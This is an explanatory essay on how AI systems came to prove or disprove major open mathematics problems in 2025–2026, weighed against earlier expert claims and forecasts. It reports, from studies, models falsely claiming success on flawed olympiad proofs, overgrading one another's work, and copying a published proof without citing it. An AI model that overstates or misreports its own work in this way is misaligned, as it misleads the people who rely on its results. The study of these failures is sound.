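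A dispute over credit followed. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and realized only later that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to the outside force, which mathematicians often ignored, after learning what the pair were doing, according to Scientific American. OpenAI denied the allegations, Scientific American reported in a separate article.

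The pair's drafts had also passed through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Diario TI, Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used this material and was not accusing the company of doing so. OpenAI said its team had not looked at any particular user's data to solve the problem, but it could not rule out that anonymized information from its products had helped improve its models earlier. The dispute leaves open how much of the work the agents did by themselves, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

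On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that blowup can happen without an outside force. Understanding AI describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. A force of zero is smooth, so an example with no force proves what OpenAI proved for the same kind of fluid. It also refutes the claim that unforced flows always stay smooth.

Tao (2026) outlines the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first calculates an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales. A theorem then shows that an exact solution must exist close to it. Similar reasoning shows, in a simpler case, that 2 has a square root. A calculator gives 1.414² = 1.999396 and 1.415² = 2.002225. Since x² changes continuously, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 must have a square of exactly 2, even though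 the calculator never finds it. The proof therefore relies partly on ordinary numerical calculation, which could not have settled the problem alone.

Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily and supplied a Lean version of the proof. Tao thinks the general strategy is clear, but that the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof. A companion proof for the Euler equations, co-authored with Matei Coiculescu, is easier to read.

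### The Riemann hypothesis

When s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

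The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x differs from the estimate that Gauss made as a teenager. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a refined version of the estimate is too high by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

Claude had already tried and failed once to prove the hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial result that it described as an unintended by-product of that attempt. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

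On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it only requires the zeros to stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told The Economist that he had never expected to see even this in his lifetime, and that he found the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (article reprinted by Hindustan Times).

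CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* dates Alpöge and Claude's work on the full hypothesis from that same day to 16 November. Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work. The proof relies on automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that Alpöge said he knew only slightly. It uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Alpöge credited Claude with the key idea of how long to make the chain, and wrote that the model "far outpaced me near the finish line".

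Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after establishing that it proved the right statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the statement matched the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

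The communities then ran several proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel and programs that other developers had written in different languages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This guards against tricks like the one behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several programs helps because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

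Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked the 175,187 files and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the project on a computer with no network connection and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

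The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The proof does not cover all of the many other L-functions that mathematicians study.

Many newspapers reported that Claude's explanation of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. In Hürriyet's *Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyuran Levent Alpöge*, he says the figure was a joke. He also admits the Lean code is untidy and contains unnecessary material. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the checking, said mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is", so it is too early to say whether the proof contains new concepts.

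A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a proof without AI. Understanding AI describes it as a 900-page draft that Masullo had shared with other mathematicians months before. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, mentions two authors, 940 pages and twelve years of work. Mathematicians were still going through the draft in late November. If the draft is correct, the hypothesis would have been settled at about the same time without AI.

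In 1976, mathematicians distrusted the computer part of the four-colour proof because they could not read it. With the Riemann hypothesis, they have more reason to trust the proof that nobody can read, because several programs have checked all of it. Masullo's draft still depends on referees and colleagues to look for mistakes, which is slower.

### Half of Yang–Mills, and three open problems

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but physicists get them by approximation, and nobody had proved that there is an exact theory to approximate. Solving the Clay problem requires constructing the theory rigorously in four dimensions and proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

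On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved existence. The physicist Peter Woit quotes the announcement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model had produced its written proof by 9 September, the day after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October.

OpenAI did not publish the proof but asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to lead an outside panel. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). Jaffe had helped Connes choose the seven problems and written the official description of the Yang–Mills problem with Witten.

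Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the panel said it was satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the existence part of the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". Woit had criticized the secrecy from the start, and the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

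The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told The Economist that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that with ten Balabans it would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, this half of the problem had stayed open mainly because too few people were willing and able to do an enormous amount of difficult work, of a kind that AI can now do in large quantities.

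Witten thinks the mass gap is different. He knows of no earlier work that would give an AI system a comparable start, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". The Clay problem requires both parts, so it remains open.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, also open, concerns equations such as y² = x³ + 1. If x and y must be whole numbers or fractions, this equation has only five solutions, including x = 2, y = 3. The similar-looking y² = x³ − 2 has infinitely many, including x = 3, y = 5. Each such equation has its own L-function, and the conjecture implies that the equation has infinitely many solutions exactly when this function is zero at one particular point. Alpöge's proof for Dirichlet L-functions does not settle the conjecture, because these equations have a different kind of L-function.

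The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations in several variables. It says that certain features of these shapes, which mathematicians can detect using calculus, always come from combinations of smaller shapes also defined by polynomial equations. By early December 2026, no one had solved either the Hodge conjecture or P versus NP, the question Cook raised in 1971.

### Why a correct proof does not yet earn the prize

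According to unwire.hk, the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, the day after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The institute was following its rules, which require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the institute could not consider it before mid-2029.

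Somebody will probably have to write out the argument for human readers, because the proof is a library of Lean code rather than a journal article. Perelman set a precedent for leaving this to others. He posted his papers online and never published them in a journal, and other mathematicians wrote the detailed accounts that convinced the field. Rubinstein has already published a draft explaining some of the methods in Alpöge's proof.

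The institute must also decide who would receive the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Port points out that the rules allow the institute to divide a prize among several people but do not mention AI. OpenAI has said it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

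None of these decisions affects whether the theorems are true. The institute has awarded a prize for only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, and it did so seven years after the last of Perelman's papers. Anyone who judged Connes's remark by the official list would therefore have to wait until nearly 2030 to learn that it was wrong.

### "Computers at all" and "computers alone"

If Connes meant that computers could contribute nothing important to solving these problems, the events of 2026 proved him wrong. Claude supplied the crucial idea about the theta lifts, in a field Alpöge did not know well. The credit dispute over Navier–Stokes does not change this, because even if Buckmaster is right about everything, he and Alpöge also relied heavily on language models, including for the later proof without an outside force.

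If Connes meant that computers could not solve the problems alone, it is harder to say whether he was wrong. Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann proof, so it is not a clear counterexample. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to being one. Port writes that a few mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts in the subject. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) emphasizes the human contribution more, noting that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

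How much credit the agents deserve depends largely on who decided to use an outside force. If people at OpenAI steered the agents towards it because they had heard about Buckmaster and Alpöge, they gave the agents a very valuable hint. If the agents chose it themselves, people did little more than select the problem, organize the work and pay for the computing. (Port puts the cost at 10 million dollars or more, and ENTER.CO cites 15 million.) The agents' use of published ideas should not count against them. Perelman built on Hamilton's work and is still credited with solving the Poincaré conjecture.

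The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes a different defence of human mathematics, from the mathematician Eugenia Cheng. She compares the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. This may be a good reason to go on valuing what mathematicians do, but it does not support Connes's remark that computers could not reach the summit, because the helicopter in her comparison does reach it.

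Connes's remark would also be defensible if he meant only the computers of 2000, since none of them could have solved any of the seven problems. But it would then be a poor answer to the people he was correcting, who thought that computers would overtake mathematics in the future. The limits of the machines of 2000 could not disprove that.

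## What did experts say language models could not do, and when did models do it?

Connes did not support his remark with an experiment. Sceptics in the 2020s could test language models on problems and count the right answers, and their counts were mostly accurate. Some only described the models they had tested. Others drew conclusions about what language models could ever do, or guessed how long a weakness would last, and those claims have been much less accurate.

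### Word problems and puzzles

One of the oldest claims is that a language model cannot go beyond its training data. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues compared such a model to a parrot that strings together pieces of language without understanding them. Their argument was about language in general, but applied to mathematics it would mean that a model can only repeat or recombine what people have already written.

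In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models reason when they solve math problems. They turned 100 questions from a popular collection of school word problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers. A model that reasons should do equally well on every version. Most models scored lower on the changed versions, though GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, dropped by less than one percentage point.

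Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy far more, by between 17.5 and 65.7 percent across the models tested. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. The team suggested that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

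The weakness was real, but the explanation went beyond the evidence, since a person in a hurry might subtract the five kiwis too. Accuracy dropped least for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one that developers have trained by reward to write out long working before it answers. This hinted that further training would reduce the problem.

Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need at least 7 moves and ten need at least 1,023. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten discs,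 even when the instructions included a correct method. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but it was right that the models had failed some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write all the moves for a large tower, and that they did well when he asked for a short program to print them.

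The token limit does not explain the failure at ten discs. If each move takes about ten tokens, 1,023 moves need about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. The models probably failed because small errors add up. A model that gets 99.5 percent of its moves right will finish a seven-disc tower without a mistake about 53 percent of the time, but a ten-disc tower less than 1 percent of the time. A steady, low error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse, which does not necessarily show a barrier to reasoning.

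### From silver to full marks

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have to write proofs for six problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard. Even Gowers, one of the few optimists in 2000, said this was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

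AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which rejected invalid ones. In early 2025, general-purpose models were poor at writing proofs in ordinary language, where they had no such check. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, too soon for the solutions to be in any training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experienced judges marked every answer out of seven, for a maximum total of 42.

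The best model available before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.3 points. The team later added newer models, and the best of these reached 12.6. Seven of the eleven models scored 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

One of the problems shows why models that did well in contests with numerical answers did so badly here. It asks for every positive whole number k such that, for all n, the average of the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle is a whole number. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so the average of the kth powers is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. It is easy to guess from this that all even k work, but nearly all the marks are for proving it. The model QwQ found that even numbers work and then gave only 2 as its final answer, apparently because its training had rewarded single answers in a box.

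The judges also found that the models had called steps trivial without proving them, and had assumed that patterns in small cases would always continue. Unlike human contestants, who usually know when they have failed, the models almost always claimed success. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade each other's work, the models gave some solutions up to 22 times as many points as the human judges had.

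The paper concluded that current models were far from capable of rigorous reasoning at olympiad level. That July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is generally harder than the American contest. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language under the contest's time limits (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI, while the official markers gave Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think the same score. AI reached full marks in 2026.

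This does not contradict the March results, which described models that anyone could use at the time. *Proof or Bluff?* also suggested that existing training methods might not be enough for precise logical work. That suggestion is harder to judge because OpenAI published few details of how it trained the new model.

### FrontierMath and "several years"

Epoch AI launched a much harder test in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a program can check them and a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing right. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems, though they had plenty of time to think and could write and run code.

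Tao and Gowers looked at some of the hardest problems for the launch. Gowers said he had no idea how to solve them, which is not a prediction about computers. Tao predicted that in the near term, anyone without access to a real expert would need a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software to solve them. Wolf (2025) also quotes him as expecting the problems to "resist AIs for several years". His reason resembled the older claim about training data. According to Sensi SL, he said the relevant data was "almost nonexistent".

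By October 2025 a single run of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 29 percent of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 49 percent at least once in 16 attempts. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 87 percent without a graduate student's help, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

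Epoch AI had meanwhile added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best score was 6.3 percent in July 2025 and 31 percent in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent in June. On 12 September 2026, 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

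The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to faulty problems. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see many of the solutions, but this access does not seem to have helped its models. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the rest.

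FrontierMath checks only answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can write a proof. But Tao's prediction was about solving these problems, and it was too pessimistic by a year or more, depending on how one reads "several".

### Tao's graduate student and the Erdős problems

Tao had made a more accurate forecast two months earlier. In September 2024 he tried o1 on research tasks and compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. His forecast, which was cautious and about right, was that one or two further improvements, together with tools such as proof assistants, might bring the models to the level of a competent student, and that they would then be useful in research.

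A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom was a good place to watch for such improvements. It collects problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand, ranging from minor puzzles to central questions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to a report on SoylentNews. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed.

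The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained in *Erdosgate* that people had believed an extraordinary claim without checking it, and in this case he was right. The episode also seemed to confirm that language models could retrieve mathematics but not create it. Tao took the milder view at the time that AI was most useful for tedious work such as searching the literature, though there had been isolated cases of progress on difficult questions.

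Three months later a model did what Weil had announced. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that the mathematical community recognized as solved autonomously by an AI system, with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and another system, Aristotle, wrote it in Lean. A website user who was good at finding earlier proofs of supposedly new AI results searched for one and found none.

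The search was necessary because Problem 397, which AI also solved that month, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing an olympiad team, according to Liu. In February Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four by itself and found that nine already had solutions in obscure papers. Retrieval was still more common than discovery, but a system that could only retrieve would not have solved the other four. Most mathematicians considered the problems solved in these early successes to be among the easier ones.

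Aletheia also produced the mathematics of a whole research paper, about numbers called eigenweights in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. This settled a question that Scott Aaronson raised in September 2025. After GPT-5 helped him with a proof, he wrote that AI could get a researcher unstuck, but that "right now" it almost certainly could not write a whole paper that was correct and good (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The words "right now" left him free to change his mind as soon as models improved.

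In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) now argues that mathematicians should discuss how to respond to AI without first settling what it can do. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe it, that AI will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks. He still warns that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. The only evidence he cites of what AI can do comes from a test that mathematicians designed to avoid such selective reporting.

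### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online. They encrypted the answers, gave anyone about a week to try the questions with AI, and then released the answers.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten research questions. Most were lemmas, or intermediate results, from larger works whose main results they considered beyond current AI systems. In their tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think had one attempt at each question and struggled with many of them. They wrote that it was not yet clear how well AI could answer research questions without an expert's help.

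An internal OpenAI model then answered about five of the ten correctly, based on expert review, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers, according to Liu. These scores are rough because the organizers did not grade the answers themselves and could not verify how much people had helped.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) removed both weaknesses in a second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran all the programs themselves, with no human help once a run had started. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams. Each academic system was a harness, a program that calls a language model many times, for instance to write a proof, look for mistakes and try again. About 30 expert referees marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. Several slightly weaker models had tried the ten problems in a screening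 test in April and solved none.

Seven of the problems received an acceptable answer from at least one system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four on its own, at about $12 per problem. Checking and retrying helped the harness *ProofCouncil* (2026) solve six, at about $350 per problem.

The answers are some of the best evidence about whether models go beyond their training data. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof of a similar result that the problem's author had published. Some of them followed the old paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that was new to the referees and unlike the human solution. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry.

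By October another harness, Ansatz, had recorded passes on all ten, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). This is weaker evidence because a language model did the grading, one of the ten answers was only partial, and the human solutions had been public since June.

### Points at distance one

In May 2026, between the two rounds of First Proof results, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane.

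A square grid is a natural first attempt. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a 10 by 10 grid has 180 pairs of points at distance 1. In a very large grid, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about two pairs per point.

Erdős saw that a grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1 if its spacing is chosen so that this distance occurs in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By Pythagoras's theorem, a point deep inside a grid with spacing 1 therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, reached by moving 1 step along one axis and 8 along the other, or 4 along one and 7 along the other. If the grid is shrunk until √65 becomes 1, there are about eight such pairs per point. Other numbers give more pairs per point, without limit, but the count grows extremely slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős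 conjectured that no arrangement of n points does essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs per point should grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.0001.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that achieve a gain of some fixed power of n. Instead of the ordinary grid, it used more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory, a field few people would have associated with the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, puts the power at only about 10⁻³⁸, so the gain doesn't reach a factor of two until n has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. But the conjecture ruled out every fixed power, so even this gain refutes it. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 0.014.

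Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Many mathematicians thought it good enough for a journal such as the *Annals of Mathematics*, according to Liu. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had helped OpenAI to verify it, called it the one interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far. The Intrinsic Perspective quotes him in *But Dumbo could already fly?*

The same essay reports that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. If this is right, the model had been capable of refuting the conjecture before anyone knew. The test is slightly unfair, because people who already know that a conjecture is false, and roughly why, can ask better questions. Still, it suggests that the timing of AI results depends partly on when someone thinks to ask.

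### The Jacobian conjecture, and one by Connes

The next famous conjecture to be settled was about formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. For example, the rule that sends the pair (x, y) to (x + y², y) is easy to undo, because the second number is still y, and subtracting its square from the first gives back x. But the rule that sends x to x² cannot be undone, because 3 and −3 both go to 9.

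The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the first rule, but for x² it is 2x, which varies from point to point. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that any rule made of polynomials can be undone if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a map from three complex variables to three others that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant but sends different points to the same point. Anyone with algebra software can check this by multiplying out the formulas and substituting the points. Other mathematicians verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-variable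 case, which Liu says experts care about most, is still open.

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten more open problems, all with Lean proofs. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices for a public model. One result disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra determines the group it comes from. Some researchers in the field suspected that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the team had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium Prize problems. Five weeks later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof.

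### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, usually after a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi cites one ranking by which the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

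Aaronson described the day in a blog post called "The Mathocalypse". The model had proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson expected some people to keep insisting that none of it counted, saying that the proofs were slop or that the problems had only ever been glorified contest puzzles.

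Some doubts about the release were reasonable. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. None of the three had a Lean proof. The Random Archivist estimates in *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* that 42 percent of the main results had one, which roughly agrees with the 290 papers that the Xena blog examined. The Economist, as quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*, counted only 127. By any of these counts, readers had to trust more than half of the papers or check them by hand. Peter Woit complained in *Slopocalypse* that the collection was disorganized and that some of the proofs were wrong.

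One result in the release, a faster way of multiplying matrices, has held up under further study. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, including when they run language models. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications and some additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and more additions.

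The saving grows with the size of the matrices. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 table of 2 by 2 matrices, so Strassen's method needs seven multiplications of these smaller matrices, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of the method reduce the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. The school method needs about n³ steps for matrices with n rows, and Strassen's needs about n^2.81.

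Decades of further work had lowered this exponent to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected that it would eventually be brought arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI's October paper lowered it to 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the advance to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which beat the world record by more than half a metre. Andreas Maier (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November that no method can lower the exponent further. The October method has no practical use so far, because it saves work only for enormous matrices.

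### How long each claim lasted

The table sets each claim beside the result that came closest to testing it.

| Claim | Made in | Later result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models imitate steps from their training data (*GSM-Symbolic*) | October 2024 | AI solves an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution, January 2026 | 15 months |
| FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years (Tao) | November 2024 | A model solves 87 percent, June 2026 | 19 months |
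| Current models are far from rigorous olympiad proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*) | March 2025 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 4 months |
| Current approaches may face fundamental barriers (*The Illusion of Thinking*) | June 2025 | AI disproves the unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | 11 months |
| AI cannot write a whole research paper right now (Aaronson) | September 2025 | Aletheia's paper on eigenweights, February 2026 | 5 months |
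| The main results of research papers are beyond current systems (Hairer and co-authors) | February 2026 | AI disproves the unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | 3 months |

Aaronson, Hairer's group and *Proof or Bluff?* described the models that existed at the time, so a better model's later success does not show that they were mistaken. The gap between each description and the later success shows how quickly the description went out of date. The gaps also depend on when somebody ran a test. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could disprove the unit distance conjecture, earlier testing would have shortened some of them.

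Whether the claim about training data holds depends on what counts as going beyond the data. A model that could only repeat known proofs would not have solved the four Erdős problems. It is less clear whether models only recombine known methods. The geometry answers in First Proof fit that description well. The unit distance proof also used established number theory, but nobody had managed to apply it to this problem in 80 years. Much respected human mathematics consists of such new combinations. First Proof did not test whether AI can invent a new theory or choose a good question, and its organizers said in June that they had no proposal for how to test either.

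### Doubts that have held

*Proof or Bluff?* warned against trusting a model's proof without careful checking. That is still good advice for proofs in ordinary language. In June 2026 the First Proof referees found the same faults that the olympiad judges had found a year earlier. The systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little detail on the hardest ones, or cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. Liu, who helped develop a program that finds errors in proofs, reports that it found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A Lean proof avoids this problem, provided the formal statement is the right one.

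AI also still fails at most hard problems. Even if all 372 groups in OpenAI's October release are correct, they cover only about 9 percent of the problems the model tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured the failures more systematically. Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered interesting and difficult. Five AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. According to Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality by then.

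## How accurate were the forecasts that gave a date or a probability?

Most of the claims so far are known from quotations, and people are more likely to repeat a quotation if it turned out to be wrong. If the Millennium Prize problems had stayed unsolved, few journalists would have had a reason to quote what Connes said in 2000. Quotations are therefore a poor guide to how well experts in general judged what computers could do. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are better evidence because their organizers ask many people the same question and record every answer before anyone knows the outcome. They can then score the good forecasts along with the bad ones.

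### How to score a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 5 percent scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. One who said 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

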